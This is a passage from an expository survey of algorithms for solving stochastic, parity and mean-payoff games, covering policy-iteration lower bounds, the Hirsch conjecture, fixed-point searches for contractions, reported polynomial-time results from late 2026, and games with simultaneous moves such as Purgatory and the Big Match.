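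Fearnley (2010), in *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration*, proved the same for MDPs, which have no opponent, by using random moves in place of the opponent's. At a random vertex in each cycle, the token takes the good exit with a tiny probability and otherwise stays in the cycle. If the cycle is closed, the token goes round until it takes that exit, just as if an opponent had chosen it. If the cycle is open, the token nearly always leaves by the player's own move first. Fearnley's result covers total and average payoffs, but Romain Hollanders, Jean-Charles Delvenne and Raphaël Jungers later found exponential behaviour in discounted MDPs whose discount factor is very close to 1.

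The successive policies in policy iteration can be made to carry out any computation that needs only polynomial memory, not just count. Fearnley and Savani proved in *The Complexity of All-switches Strategy Improvement* (2015) that predicting whether policy iteration will ever make a particular switch is PSPACE-complete, for parity games and several related types. *A Parity Game Tale of Two Counters* (2018) gives a single family of parity games on which three other kinds of algorithm take exponential time.

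All these lower bounds hold without unproven assumptions, but they show only that particular methods can be slow, which doesn't prove that the games themselves are hard to solve. For example, an MDP on which Howard's rule takes 10^15 rounds is still easy to solve with a linear program.

### The Hirsch conjecture and short paths

A better rule for choosing switches might avoid the counting. One candidate, Cunningham's rule, goes through the possible switches in a fixed circular order. *An exponential lower bound for Cunningham's rule* (2013) showed that this rule can take exponentially many steps. A similar search for a good rule began earlier in linear programming.

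The inequalities of a linear program define a region with flat sides, called a *polytope* if it is bounded. The simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges of the polytope, improving the objective as it goes. Loff and Skomra (2024), in *Smoothed Analysis of Deterministic Discounted and Mean-Payoff Games*, explain that this corresponds exactly to policy iteration for MDPs. In one form of the linear program, the corners are the positional policies, and a step along an edge changes the move at one position. Researchers have used this correspondence to turn MDPs that are slow for policy iteration into linear programs that are slow for the simplex method.

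In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that a walk between two corners of a polytope with f facets in d dimensions never needs more than f − d edges. For a cube, the bound is 6 − 3 = 3, which is the number of edges between opposite corners. Francisco Santos refuted the conjecture with a polytope in dimension 43, as *Non-realizability of 4091 topological prismatoids* (2026) recounts. The known counterexamples exceeded Hirsch's bound by only a few percent. The weaker *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, that the number of edges needed is at most some fixed polynomial in f and d, remained open.

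OpenAI disproved the weaker conjecture on November 24, 2026. Kalai, who had led a public collaboration on it in 2010, welcomed the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). In OpenAI's polytopes, the shortest path along edges between the two farthest corners grows faster than any fixed power of the number of facets. Therefore, no version of the simplex method that only walks along edges can run in polynomial time on every linear program, however well it chooses its steps. The number of steps might still never be exponential, because Kalai and Daniel Kleitman proved a quasipolynomial upper bound in 1992.

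The disproof has much less bearing on methods that leave the edges. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) shows that short paths exist if the steps may also cut through the interior in certain directions. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, expects the disproof to have little practical effect, since the smallest of OpenAI's polytopes has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Real simplex programs also shift the inequalities slightly as they run, and Huiberts and coworkers had already shown that a version of the simplex method that does this takes polynomial time.

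The disproof did not make linear programming any harder either. On the same day, OpenAI released a *strongly polynomial* algorithm for it. The number of arithmetic operations such an algorithm needs depends only on the number of unknowns and inequalities, not on how many digits the coefficients have. Since an MDP can be written as a linear program, this gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for MDPs with any discount factor.

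Two policies for n positions differ in at most n moves, so at most n switches turn one into the other, and distance is not what makes an optimal policy hard to find. In a discounted game, a player can also order the switches so that each one improves her policy. The proof uses a smaller game in which she may choose only the moves of her current policy and one optimal policy. Unless her current policy is already optimal, some switch in this smaller game improves it, and every available switch is to a move of the optimal policy. She makes an improving switch and repeats the argument, reaching an optimal policy after at most n switches.

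Friedmann's games therefore have short improving paths that Howard's rule does not follow. Finding these paths is hard, since the argument that they exist relies on already knowing an optimal policy. Black and Steiner (2026) proved that for linear programs in general, computing the shortest sequence of simplex steps to an optimum is NP-hard.

### Bounds below 2^n

A fixed discount factor is enough to guarantee that policy iteration is fast. Yinyu Ye proved that for an MDP with n positions and m moves in total, Howard's method needs at most some constant multiple of

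(mn/(1 − γ)) · log(n/(1 − γ))

rounds. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, removed the factor n and proved that the improved bound,

(m/(1 − γ)) · log(n/(1 − γ)),

also holds with two players. This was the first strongly polynomial algorithm for two-player games with a fixed discount factor.

The proof shows that policy iteration permanently eliminates bad moves. One round of policy iteration reduces the error at least as much as one round of value iteration, so the error falls by a factor of γ or better. If the player's current policy is not optimal, at least one of its moves accounts for at least about (1 − γ)/n of the error, and any later policy that used this move would have at least that much error. After roughly log(n/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ) rounds, the error is smaller than that, so no later policy uses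 the move. Since there are only m moves to eliminate, the total number of rounds is at most about m log(n/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ). This bound is about 14,000 for γ = 0.9, n = 100 and m = 200, but it is too large to be useful for γ = 1 − 2^(−50), which is consistent with the exponential lower bounds.

Random choices help whatever the discount factor is. In 1995 Walter Ludwig adapted a randomized version of the simplex method to simple stochastic games. Suppose the maximizer has two moves at each of her positions. She picks one position at random, keeps her current move there fixed, and solves the smaller game by the same method. If the other move at that position would then improve her policy, she switches to it and continues from the improved policy. Otherwise she is done.

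To see why this saves work, rank the positions by how well she could do if she had to keep her current move there. After the switch, she is doing better than any policy that keeps the old move at the position she picked. She will therefore never go back to it, nor to her old move at any position with a lower rank. On average, this settles about half of the positions at once. If f(n) is the expected number of switches, then

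f(n) ≤ f(n − 1) + 1 + (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(n − 1))/n,

and it follows that f(n) is at most e^(2√n). For n = 100, that is about 5 × 10^8, compared with 10^30 policies. The bound is *subexponential*, because √n grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, but for n = 1,000 it is already about 3 × 10^27.

For games with more than two moves per position, the earlier analysis gave an exponent proportional to √(n · ln(m/√n)). *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, 2026) reduced this to √(n · ln(m/n)) without changing the algorithm. If every position has three moves, the exponent falls from order √(n · ln n) to order √n. The older proof also covered linear programs, where a solution may combine the inequalities in many ways, whereas Zwick's proof uses the fact that every policy contains exactly one move for each position.

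Other algorithms are fast when a game has few coins, however many vertices the players own. Gimbert and Horn's algorithm searches through the k! orders of k coins and computes the values that each order leads to. An order passes the test if the values come out in that same order and each coin has a positive chance of leading directly to a region that ranks higher. The second condition is needed because a wrong order can also produce values that match it when play might go on forever.

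Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen replaced the factor k! with 2^k by combining value iteration with working backwards. They treat the current estimates for the coins as final payoffs, solve the remaining game without chance exactly, and then update each coin to the average of its two successors. Some 2 · ln(2^(5k+1)) · 2^k rounds bring the estimates so close to the true values that rounding to a fraction with a denominator of at most 4^k makes them exact. The total time is proportional to

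k · 2^k · (k · log k + n).

With 20 coins, this means about 150 million rounds instead of 2.4 × 10^18 orders. The row of coins that sends the token back to the start is the worst case for this method. Auger and colleagues later proved that when all the coins are fair, ordinary policy iteration is nearly as good, since it takes at most 2^k times a polynomial number of rounds.

The quasipolynomial algorithm for parity games that Calude and colleagues found in 2017 adds a short record of the play so far to each position, rather than improving values or policies. The record describes chains of visits in which the highest number between one visit and the next is even, which favours the first player. It holds at most one chain of each length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the algorithm combines shorter chains into longer ones as a binary counter carries digits. In a game with n vertices, a chain of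 more than n visits must contain the same vertex twice, so the token has completed a cycle whose highest number is even.

The record needs to store only one number from the game for each chain. If d different numbers occur, there are about d^(log₂ n) possible records, which equals n^(log₂ d). The first player wins the parity game exactly when she can force a long enough chain. Kalmár's method can decide whether she can, because she has to reach a target in a game where each position pairs a vertex with a record. The method takes time roughly proportional to the number of moves in that game. Calude and colleagues bound the running time at about n^(log₂ d + 6), which is polynomial for any fixed d.

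### Why policy iteration is fast in practice

Loff and Skomra note that policy iteration has performed very well in benchmarks with one player and with two, despite the exponential lower bounds. One possible reason is that the slow games depend on finely tuned payoffs, which real data would not contain. *Smoothed analysis* makes this idea precise by measuring how long an algorithm takes after random noise slightly changes each number in the worst input an adversary can choose. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced the approach to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice. With noise of standard deviation 1/φ, their version of the simplex method takes time polynomial in φ and the size of the linear program.

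Endre Boros and colleagues claimed a similar result for mean-payoff games in 2011 but later retracted it. Loff and Skomra recovered part of it in 2024 for discounted and mean-payoff games without chance. They scaled the payoffs to lie between −1 and 1, added noise, and proved that a variant of policy iteration then takes time polynomial in n and φ with high probability. Their proof applies only to *ergodic* graphs, where every starting vertex has the same long-run value.

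Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (October 2026) removed this restriction in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*. They also proved that the average running time over the noise is polynomial, which is a stronger guarantee than Loff and Skomra's. An algorithm that is fast for 99.9 percent of the noise could still take exponentially long on the rest, and running it again wouldn't help, because the noise is part of the input.

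The algorithm runs policy iteration with discount factors 1 − 1/e, 1 − 1/e², 1 − 1/e³ and so on (about 0.63, 0.86 and 0.95). Each run is fast as long as the discount factor is not too close to 1. Noise makes it unlikely that two moves are almost equally good. Without near-ties, the optimal policies usually stop changing at a moderate discount factor, so the algorithm rarely has to use factors very close to 1.

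The shape of the game's graph can also make policy iteration fast, even without noise. *The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial* (Mei, Sun and Ye, 2026) considers games without chance in which no cycle contains moves of both players, so play can return to an earlier position only if the same player makes every move in between. A simple form of policy iteration solves all such games in at most a constant times n^6 · m^4 · (log n)^4 steps, even when the shape isn't known in advance. The paper mentions chess and Go as examples of play that mostly moves forward, but n, the number of positions, is astronomical in those games.

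Neither explanation covers games with chance. In *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Christ and Yannakakis constructed MDPs on which Howard's rule behaves like a binary counter and takes a number of rounds exponential in a fixed power of n. This remains true however the payoffs are changed, as long as each moves by at most one over some polynomial in n. Simple stochastic games include MDPs of this kind, so noise in the payoffs cannot fully explain why policy iteration solves these games quickly. The counterexample applies only to Howard's rule, so another way of choosing switches might still be fast under noise.

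## From the value equations to a polynomial-time algorithm

Value iteration and policy iteration both repeatedly improve a guess. The algorithm that put Condon's games in P instead uses the value equations to test points and rule out regions, as you might find a word in a dictionary by opening it in the middle and ruling out half.

With one unknown, this is ordinary bisection. In the earlier example, a player stays at one position and collects 1 − γ per move, so the value equation is v = 1 − γ + γv. With γ = 1 − 2^(−50), bisection comes within one millionth of the true value, 1, in 20 rounds, while value iteration needs 1.6 × 10^16. The first test is v = 1/2. The right-hand side is larger than 1/2, so the true value lies above 1/2, and the next test is v = 3/4. The right-hand side exceeds v by only a tiny amount, but this doesn't slow bisection, which uses only the direction of the difference.

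### Which direction to trust

With several unknowns, some of the directions can be wrong. If the coins' equations are substituted into the players', the four-vertex game has two unknowns and the map

T(x, y) = (max((1 + y)/2, x/2), min((1 + y)/2, x/2)),

whose fixed point is x = 2/3, y = 1/3. At the point (0.7, 0.9), T gives (0.95, 0.35). It pushes x up, although the true x is lower than 0.7.

The contraction property guarantees that the push on y is correct. If the largest error in any coordinate is e, then after applying T every error is at most γe. So the coordinate with the largest error must move towards its true value, while the others may move either way. But the searcher doesn't know which coordinate has the largest error.

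Even so, every query eliminates part of the search space. Suppose T maps (1/2, 1/2) to (3/4, 1/4), pushing x up and y down. The two diagonals cut the unit square into four triangles. In the left triangle, x is below 1/2 and differs from 1/2 by more than y does. If the fixed point were there, x would have the largest error and T would push it down. T pushes x up, so the fixed point can't be in the left triangle. The downward push on y rules out the top triangle in the same way, so this query eliminates half the square.

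With d unknowns, 2d pyramids surround the query point, and the answer to the query eliminates at least one from each opposite pair. For contractions in straight-line distance, an answer eliminates everything on one side of a plane. The remaining region is convex, and *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* cites a 1999 method that searches convex regions with few queries. But the value equations of a game contract only in the maximum norm, and removing pyramids can leave a very irregular region.

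### Few queries, long computations

In 2024 Chen and colleagues proved that for any remaining region, some query point eliminates at least half of it whatever the answer is. Until the search finds a point that T barely moves, a small cube around the fixed point always survives. If this cube has side r, the remaining region would be too small to contain it after about d · log₂(1/r) queries, so the search must find such a point by then. For one of Condon's games with 100 vertices in its halting form, where the contraction factor is 1 − 2^(−309), about 82,000 queries are enough to decide whether the value exceeds 1/2, while value iteration may need about 10^95 rounds.

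But the proof gives no fast way to find the right query point. It relies on Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map from a cube to itself has a fixed point. The algorithm found its query points by trying every point on a fine grid, and for the game with 100 vertices, the number of grid points has more than 15,000 digits.

Feodorov and Haslebacher (2026), in *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of $\ell_\infty$-Contractions*, replaced the grid with a calculation of volumes. The remaining region is always a cube with some pyramids cut out of it, and they showed how to compute the volume of such a shape. They also settle for queries guaranteed to eliminate only a fraction 1/(4d) of the region. This takes more queries, but they can find each one in time (log(1/ε))^(c · d · log d), where ε is the accuracy and c is a constant. For fixed d, this time is polynomial in log(1/ε), but it is still exponential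 in d.

They reduced this to subexponential time with a decomposition theorem that Chen and colleagues had proved. It splits the coordinates into two blocks and runs an outer search on one of them. For each outer query, an inner search holds the outer coordinates fixed and solves for the rest. How T then changes the outer coordinates gives the answer to the outer query. The total number of queries is the product of the numbers for the two blocks, but the time to choose each query depends only on the size of its block.

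The outer search works only if the answers to its queries could all come from a single map that never moves two points further apart. Chen and colleagues ensure this by keeping the inner search's solutions at least as close together as the corresponding outer queries. Each earlier solution confines the new one to a box. These boxes have parallel sides and every two of them overlap, so they all share a point, which means a suitable solution exists.

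Feodorov and Haslebacher divide d coordinates into about √d blocks of √d each, such as ten blocks of ten when d = 100. The number of queries and the time to choose them are then both exponential in about √d, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. For simple stochastic games, this roughly matches Ludwig's subexponential bound without using randomness.

Chen and colleagues have since found a simpler way to choose the queries. The map in their Brouwer argument never moves two points further apart in the maximum norm, so older fixed-point algorithms can find the query point too.

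### Quasipolynomial time

Two groups independently found quasipolynomial-time algorithms in October 2026. OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts that month included such algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. Lance Fortnow's catalogue, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists them as one family. For an input of length L, the algorithm for stochastic mean-payoff games takes time L^(c · log L) for some constant c. It relies on the value equations being monotone.

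The algorithm by Ashkan Soleymani and Gabriele Farina in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* works for every contraction in the maximum norm, monotone or not. It keeps a cube that contains the fixed point and shortens its sides by one eighth in each round. For each coordinate, it moves one of the two opposite faces inwards. This is a mistake only if the fixed point lies in the slice being cut off, so the choice of face matters only when the fixed point is close to one of them. Shrinking the side from 1 to 2^(−100) takes 520 rounds.

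To find the directions, the algorithm divides the coordinates of a box into those with short sides and those with long sides. It solves for each group separately, holding the other coordinates at the centre of the box, and combines the two solutions into one query. The directions are reliable only for faces that the fixed point almost touches, so the algorithm repeats the procedure on boxes with slightly shifted faces and takes a majority vote.

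Shifting the faces by equal small steps would take exponentially many repetitions. Soleymani and Farina choose the shifts by a method based on boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines many weak predictors into a reliable one. This brings the number of repetitions down to a power of log(1/(γε)) with an exponent proportional to log d, where γ here stands for the gap between the contraction factor and 1. Since the coordinates can be halved only about log₂ d times, the total running time is

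(log(1/(γε)))^(C · (log d)²)

for some constant C.

Algorithms that rely on monotonicity alone cannot do much better if they learn about the map only through queries. Every monotone map on a finite grid has a fixed point, and finding one is enough to solve Condon's games. But Chen, Yannakakis and three others proved that this can require as many queries as the number of digits in each coordinate raised to a power proportional to log d. Their lower bound needs no unproven assumption and holds even for randomized algorithms and for maps with a single fixed point. A polynomial-time search based on queries therefore had to use the contraction property as well.

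### The search of November 2026

OpenAI published such a search on November 24, 2026, in the manuscript *Strongly polynomial linear programming*. Kalai's list of that week's results includes a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal play in stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information, a class that contains Condon's games. By the reductions described earlier, parity and mean-payoff games, both stochastic and ordinary, are also in P, and so is checking programs against specifications in the modal μ-calculus.

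*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) restates the search and proves that it works. Suppose the search must find a point within about ε/2 of the unknown fixed point v. Each coordinate i of the answer must then satisfy two constraints, being at least v_i − ε/2 and at most v_i + ε/2. Whenever a query point violates any of these constraints, the map moves it in the right direction for the one it violates by the largest amount.

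Since v is unknown, the algorithm keeps a pool of guesses. Each guess consists of up to four demands, with a number for each, such as "coordinate 3 must be at least 0.62". All the guesses start with the same weight. Each round has four steps.

1. The algorithm computes a proposal y. For each guess, it finds the demand that y fails by the most according to that guess, and it chooses y to minimize the weighted total of these shortfalls.
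2. A smaller copy of the same procedure receives y and returns a query point x.
3. The algorithm applies the map to x and records a direction for each coordinate. If x lies above y in that coordinate, the direction is up, and if it lies below, the direction is down. If the two are equal, the direction is the map's push.
4. Every guess has in effect bet that y should move to satisfy its worst-failed demand. The algorithm multiplies the guess's weight by 17/16 if the recorded direction agrees, by 15/16 if it disagrees, and by 1 if the guess counts all its demands as met. (A small share of the weight goes to the smaller copy, which adjusts it in its own rounds.)

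After its last round, the procedure returns the median of the query points in each coordinate. If more than half of the points satisfy a bound such as "at least 0.62" in a coordinate, the median does too.

Since y minimizes the total shortfall, moving y slightly in the recorded directions cannot reduce it. Correct bets therefore never outweigh wrong ones, and the total weight of the pool never rises. But if too many rounds failed, the guesses with the true numbers would gain weight on average and eventually weigh more than the whole pool, which is impossible. So most rounds must succeed, and the median then meets every demand.

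The algorithm needs the smaller copies because the map's push is reliable only for the demand that a guess fails worst, and it may not be clear from the guess which demand that is. Each level of copies gives more weight to the demands that earlier proposals failed badly. The innermost level makes no queries and returns the median of all the proposals made at the levels above it.

The proof starts by giving each of the 2d demands an equal share of importance. At each level, a demand's share grows by a factor of 5/2 if the proposal failed it badly, and otherwise shrinks to no less than 5/8 of its size. If most of the D proposals failed the same demand badly, its share would be at least (5/4)^D/(2d). The algorithm chooses D large enough to make this bound more than 1. Since a share can't exceed 1, the median of the proposals must be good enough.

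The pool is far too large to list. With four coordinates, a contraction factor of 1 − 2^(−100) and an accuracy of 2^(−100), it contains about 10^315 guesses. The algorithm instead groups guesses whose bets have been the same so far and stores one weight per group. Each round splits the groups at only a few new places, so the number of groups stays polynomial.

The number of queries also stays polynomial, but it is enormous. There are at least 524,289 rounds at each level, and the number of levels grows with log d, so the total is on the order of d^60 times the number of digits. On the four-vertex game, which policy iteration solves in two rounds, the constants in Lu and colleagues' proof give more than 8 × 10^62 queries. The theorem settles the complexity class of Condon's problem, but it doesn't give a usable program.

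### From an approximate answer to an exact policy

The search takes time polynomial in the number of digits needed to write the accuracy and the gap between the contraction factor and 1. For Condon's games, both numbers of digits are polynomial in the size of the game, so the search runs in polynomial time. For example, the halting form of a game with 100 vertices has a gap of 2^(−309), and an error below 2^(−203) cannot change the answer to Condon's question, so the search takes time polynomial in 309 rather than 2^309.

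The search must find a point close to the fixed point, not just one that the map hardly moves. In a contraction with gap γ, a point that the map moves by at most ε can still be as far as ε/γ from the fixed point. The earlier program stopped too soon on a row of coins because it checked only how far the point moved. The search avoids this error by working with more digits, 309 in this example.

Finding an optimal policy requires higher accuracy, and therefore longer chains. With about 5n coins each, the chains change every winning probability by less than 16^(−n). Any two different winning probabilities in the original game differ by at least 16^(−n), so any policy that is optimal in the halting game is also optimal in the original.

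In the halting game, a player picks whichever successor has the better estimated value. The true values are again fractions with a common denominator, which is at most 2^51,000 for 100 vertices and chains of 508 coins. Estimates with slightly more than 51,000 binary digits therefore correctly rank any two successors whose values differ. If the values are equal, the player can pick either successor, because moves that satisfy the value equations of a halting game are optimal. Reading off the whole policy takes linear time.

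For games without chance, Lu and colleagues use another method that works even when the map is not a contraction. At the approximate fixed point, they record which move attains the maximum or minimum at each vertex. The map is linear on the region where those moves remain the best. The smallest distance between a point in that region and its image under the map is either zero or at least 2^(−p), where p = 64(L + 1)^4 and L is the length of the description. So if the approximate point is less than 2^(−p) from its image, the region contains an exact fixed point, which a linear program can find. The required accuracy is again extreme, at about 6.7 billion binary digits for a 100-bit description.

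### When the values do not reveal the moves

In a mean-payoff game, a player who knows the value of every vertex may still not know which move to make. Suppose the maximizer owns a vertex p, where she can stay and receive −1 or move to q and receive 0. Once the token reaches q, it stays there forever and she receives 0 each turn. Both vertices have value 0, because she can move from p to q and average 0. Staying at p and moving to q both lead to a vertex of value 0, but if she always stays, she averages −1.

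Discounting removes this problem. Staying at p once is worth −1 + γ · 0 = −1 and leaving is worth 0, so comparing the two values immediately gives the right move.

Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, proved that finding optimal policies for a mean-payoff game when all the values are known is equivalent, up to polynomial factors, to solving the game from scratch. Andersson and Miltersen had asked whether this was true. Friedmann had already proved the corresponding result for parity games, and Marcello Mamino had proved it for stochastic mean-payoff games, but Mamino's method needs random moves.

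Dorfman and Zwick turn an arbitrary game into one where every vertex has the original game's highest value, without needing to know that value. They then build a second game with the opposite values and combine the two into a game whose values are the averages of the first two games' values. These averages are all 0, so knowing them doesn't help find optimal policies. But finding optimal policies for polynomially many games of this kind is enough to solve the original game.

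They also proved that the problem is just as hard when one player's optimal policy is known. The other player can quickly compute a best reply to that policy, but this reply may do badly against a different policy, so it need not be optimal.

A second number for each vertex, called its *bias*, solves this problem. We can use it to compare vertices that have the same long-run average by what the player gains or loses along the way. In the example, p and q both have bias 0. Staying at p gives −1 + 0 and moving to q gives 0 + 0, so she should leave p.

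When Dorfman and Zwick's paper appeared in October 2026, their equivalence was a reason to think that recovering a policy was hard. The equivalence still holds, but both tasks have had polynomial-time algorithms since November. For mean-payoff games, the algorithm can find the moves from the values of a discounted version with γ close enough to 1.

### Weakly and strongly polynomial

The fixed-point search is *weakly polynomial*, meaning it may take more steps when the numbers in the input have more digits. Khachiyan's 1979 algorithm for linear programming is also weakly polynomial. As Huiberts explains, longer numbers slow each of its arithmetic operations and also increase the number of operations. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, such as OpenAI's for linear programming, longer numbers only slow each operation.

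The definition also requires that the numbers in the calculation never become too long. Without this condition, an algorithm could square 2 a hundred times in a row and produce a number with about 2^100 binary digits, and this would count as only a hundred operations.

The distinction makes no difference for Condon's original games, because all the coins are fair and the input contains no long numbers. It matters for mean-payoff and discounted games, where a small graph may have payoffs with thousands of digits.

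Lu and colleagues used OpenAI's search to build a strongly polynomial algorithm for two-player discounted games without chance, whatever the discount factor. The algorithm keeps a policy for each player. The maximizer's policy guarantees her at least L(s) from each position s, and the minimizer's policy holds her to at most U(s), so the true value lies between the two. A fixed-point search around the midpoint of L and U gives both players new moves, and the largest gap between U and L falls by at least half.

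Halving the gap could still take a number of rounds that depends on the payoffs, since the gap could start at 10^1000 and have to fall below 10^(−1000). The algorithm avoids this dependence because, in a graph with n vertices and m edges, all possible gaps lie in at most mn(n + 1) bands. Within a band, the ratio of the largest gap to the smallest does not depend on the payoffs or the discount factor. The algorithm therefore spends only polynomially many rounds in each band and skips the empty stretches between bands. Each fixed-point search also avoids long numbers by replacing them with short integers that give the same result in every comparison that matters.

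The algorithm handles random vertices by removing them one at a time. It treats the removed vertex as an end of the game with payoff x and, because the correct x is unknown, solves the smaller game with x left as a symbol. Whenever it has to compare x with a number y, it solves the smaller game with x = y and computes the value the removed vertex would then have. If that value is larger than y, the correct x is also larger than y.

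Solving the smaller game once with a symbol can require solving it many times with numbers, so each random vertex roughly squares the running time. For k random vertices and a graph of size N, the bound is N^(c · 2^k) for some constant c. This is strongly polynomial for any fixed k, but ten random vertices multiply the exponent by about a thousand. The bound also covers mean-payoff games. If all the random vertices are fair coins and the players only win or lose, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen's older method is much faster, because its running time grows only slightly faster than 2^k.

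## What a player cannot see: simultaneous moves and hidden states

The polynomial-time algorithm of November 2026 solves games in which the players take turns and always know where the token is. If they move at the same time, neither knows what the other will do. In poker, neither knows the other's cards, and a doctor usually has to infer a disease from its symptoms. Even when the input lists every position, missing information like this can mean that an optimal policy needs irrational probabilities, is too long to write down, or cannot be computed by any algorithm.

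### An irrational value

In one small game, both players secretly choose A or B. If their choices differ, she wins. If both choose B, he wins. If both choose A, a fair coin decides whether he wins or they play another round. If v is her chance of winning, each round has this table:

| | He chooses A | He chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses A | v/2 | 1 |
| She chooses B | 1 | 0 |

Suppose she chooses A with probability p. She then wins with probability p · v/2 + 1 − p if he chooses A, and with probability p if he chooses B. At the optimum both equal v, so p = v and

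v² − 4v + 2 = 0.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. It is both her chance of winning and the probability with which she should choose A, and it is irrational. The values of Condon's games, by contrast, are always fractions with fairly short denominators. An algorithm can still describe 2 − √2 exactly by giving the polynomial v² − 4v + 2 and an interval that contains this root but not the other.

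*New algorithms for solving stochastic games* (Oliu-Barton, 2018) gives an algorithm that computes such descriptions for every stochastic game with simultaneous moves. If both players fix positional policies that never randomize, Cramer's rule gives the maximizing player's payoff as a ratio N/D of two determinants. For a guess z at the game's value, the algorithm fills a table with N − zD for every pair of such policies. Luc Attia and Oliu-Barton proved that the minimax value of this table is positive if z is too low and negative if z is too high, so the algorithm can search for the game's value by bisection.

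In the small game, the table's entry is −z/2 if both players choose A, 1 − z if they choose differently, and −z if both choose B. The table's value is 1/14 for the guess z = 0.5 and −1/85 for z = 0.6, so the game's true value lies between 0.5 and 0.6.

The table has one row for each of her deterministic positional policies, so ten positions with two moves each give 1,024 rows. The running time is polynomial in the number of rows and therefore exponential in the number of positions. The best earlier method took doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grew exponentially.

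### A value that no policy guarantees

If the players drop the coin and play another round whenever both choose A, she no longer has an optimal policy. In the usual story for this version, she is hiding behind a wall and wants to run home, while he is holding a single snowball. She can hide (A) or run (B), and he can wait (A) or throw (B). He wins only if he throws at the moment she runs.

If she runs with probability 1/1000 in each round, she wins with probability at least 0.999. If he waits forever, she will eventually get home, and if he throws, she will probably still be hidden. By running with a smaller probability in each round, she can bring her chance of winning as close to 1 as she likes, so the value of the game is 1. But she cannot guarantee winning with probability 1. If she never runs, he can wait forever, and if she might run, he can throw in the first round in which she might,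 which gives him some chance of hitting her.

In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett studied such games, which he called recursive games. He proved that they have values and that each player can get as close to the value as she likes with a positional policy.

A slightly different game shows where the optimal policy has gone. Suppose that he wins with some small probability δ each time both choose A. The same calculation as before gives the value

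1/(1 + √δ),

and she should run with probability √δ/(1 + √δ). As δ shrinks to zero, the value rises to 1 and her chance of running falls to 0. The optimal policies therefore approach the policy of never running, which never wins.

Value iteration also slows down. Without δ, its estimates are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so the error after k rounds is 1/(k + 1). Getting within one millionth of the true value takes about a million rounds, even though the game has only one position and two moves for each player.

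### Probabilities too small to write down

Kristoffer Hansen, Michal Koucký and Peter Bro Miltersen showed in 2009 how much worse this becomes with more positions. In their game, Purgatory, she must get through n rounds of the snowball game in a row. She advances whenever the choices differ. If both choose A, she goes back to the first round, and if both choose B, she loses the game, yet the game's value is still 1.

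Suppose that she wants to win with probability at least 1 − ε, and let p_i be her probability of choosing B in round i. He can reply by choosing B in round i and A in all the others. Each time she reaches round i, she loses with probability p_i. To win from there, she has to choose B in every later round, which happens with probability at most

p_(i+1) · p_(i+2) · … · p_n.

Otherwise she starts again. So p_i can be at most about ε times this product. That makes p_n at most ε, the one before it about ε², then ε⁴ and ε⁸, with the exponent doubling in each earlier round. The precise bound for the first round is

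(ε²/(1 − ε))^(2^(n−2)).

With ten rounds and ε = 0.1, she has to choose B in the first round with a probability below 10^(−500). With 40 rounds, that probability has more than 500 billion zeros after the decimal point. It cannot be exactly zero, because he would then choose A in that round forever.

*Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) proves that either player may need such probabilities in general. Even with a single position where play can continue, the probabilities may have to be exponentially small in the number of moves. These bounds rest on no unproven assumption, and they rule out any fast method that writes out a near-optimal positional policy digit by digit, but not every fast method of finding the value. Hansen, Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen later proved that value iteration and policy iteration can both need doubly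 exponentially many rounds on these games.

### Approximating the value

With discounting, approximation again takes only polynomial time. Shapley's value equations for simultaneous moves still form a contraction, and evaluating them at a point takes only one small linear program for each position. Soleymani and Farina (2026) pointed out in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* that a polynomial-time search for the fixed points of contractions would therefore approximate the values of Shapley's games in polynomial time. The search that Lu and colleagues restate is such an algorithm, since it doesn't require players to take turns.

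This does not settle the undiscounted case, because the search takes longer when the discount factor has more digits, and approximating the undiscounted value of Purgatory requires many digits. Discounting acts like a small chance δ of losing after each move. With n rounds, it lowers Purgatory's value by roughly δ^(1/2^n), so with ten rounds, keeping the error to 0.1 requires a δ of around 10^(−1024). Each further round doubles the number of digits in δ. Oliu-Barton proved that for n positions with p moves each, a δ with about p^n digits is always enough, and that some games need about p^(n/2) digits.

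When the payoff is a long-run average, a near-optimal policy may need unlimited memory. In the Big Match, for example, one player writes down 0 or 1 each day and the other guesses which. The guesser receives a payoff of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The first time the guesser chooses 1, that day's payoff repeats forever.

He can hold her to an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin each day, but none of her positional policies guarantees her anything. If she guesses 1 with some fixed positive probability, he always writes 0, and she eventually makes a wrong guess that lasts forever. If she never guesses 1, he always writes 1, and she is always wrong. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that she can get as close to 1/2 as she likes by keeping count of his choices and guessing 1 more readily the more often he has written it. The count has no upper limit, so no fixed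 amount of memory is enough.

For a long time it was unclear whether approximate values had short proofs. A 2004 paper claimed that they did for games in which one player tries to reach a target, but Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis found an error in it. Later work used floating-point numbers, which store 2^(−2^n) by storing only its exponent. This made near-optimal policies short again, but nobody knew how to check one without first solving an NP-complete problem. Subtraction was one obstacle, because 1/2 and 2^(−2^n) are both short in floating point but their difference has about 2^n binary digits.

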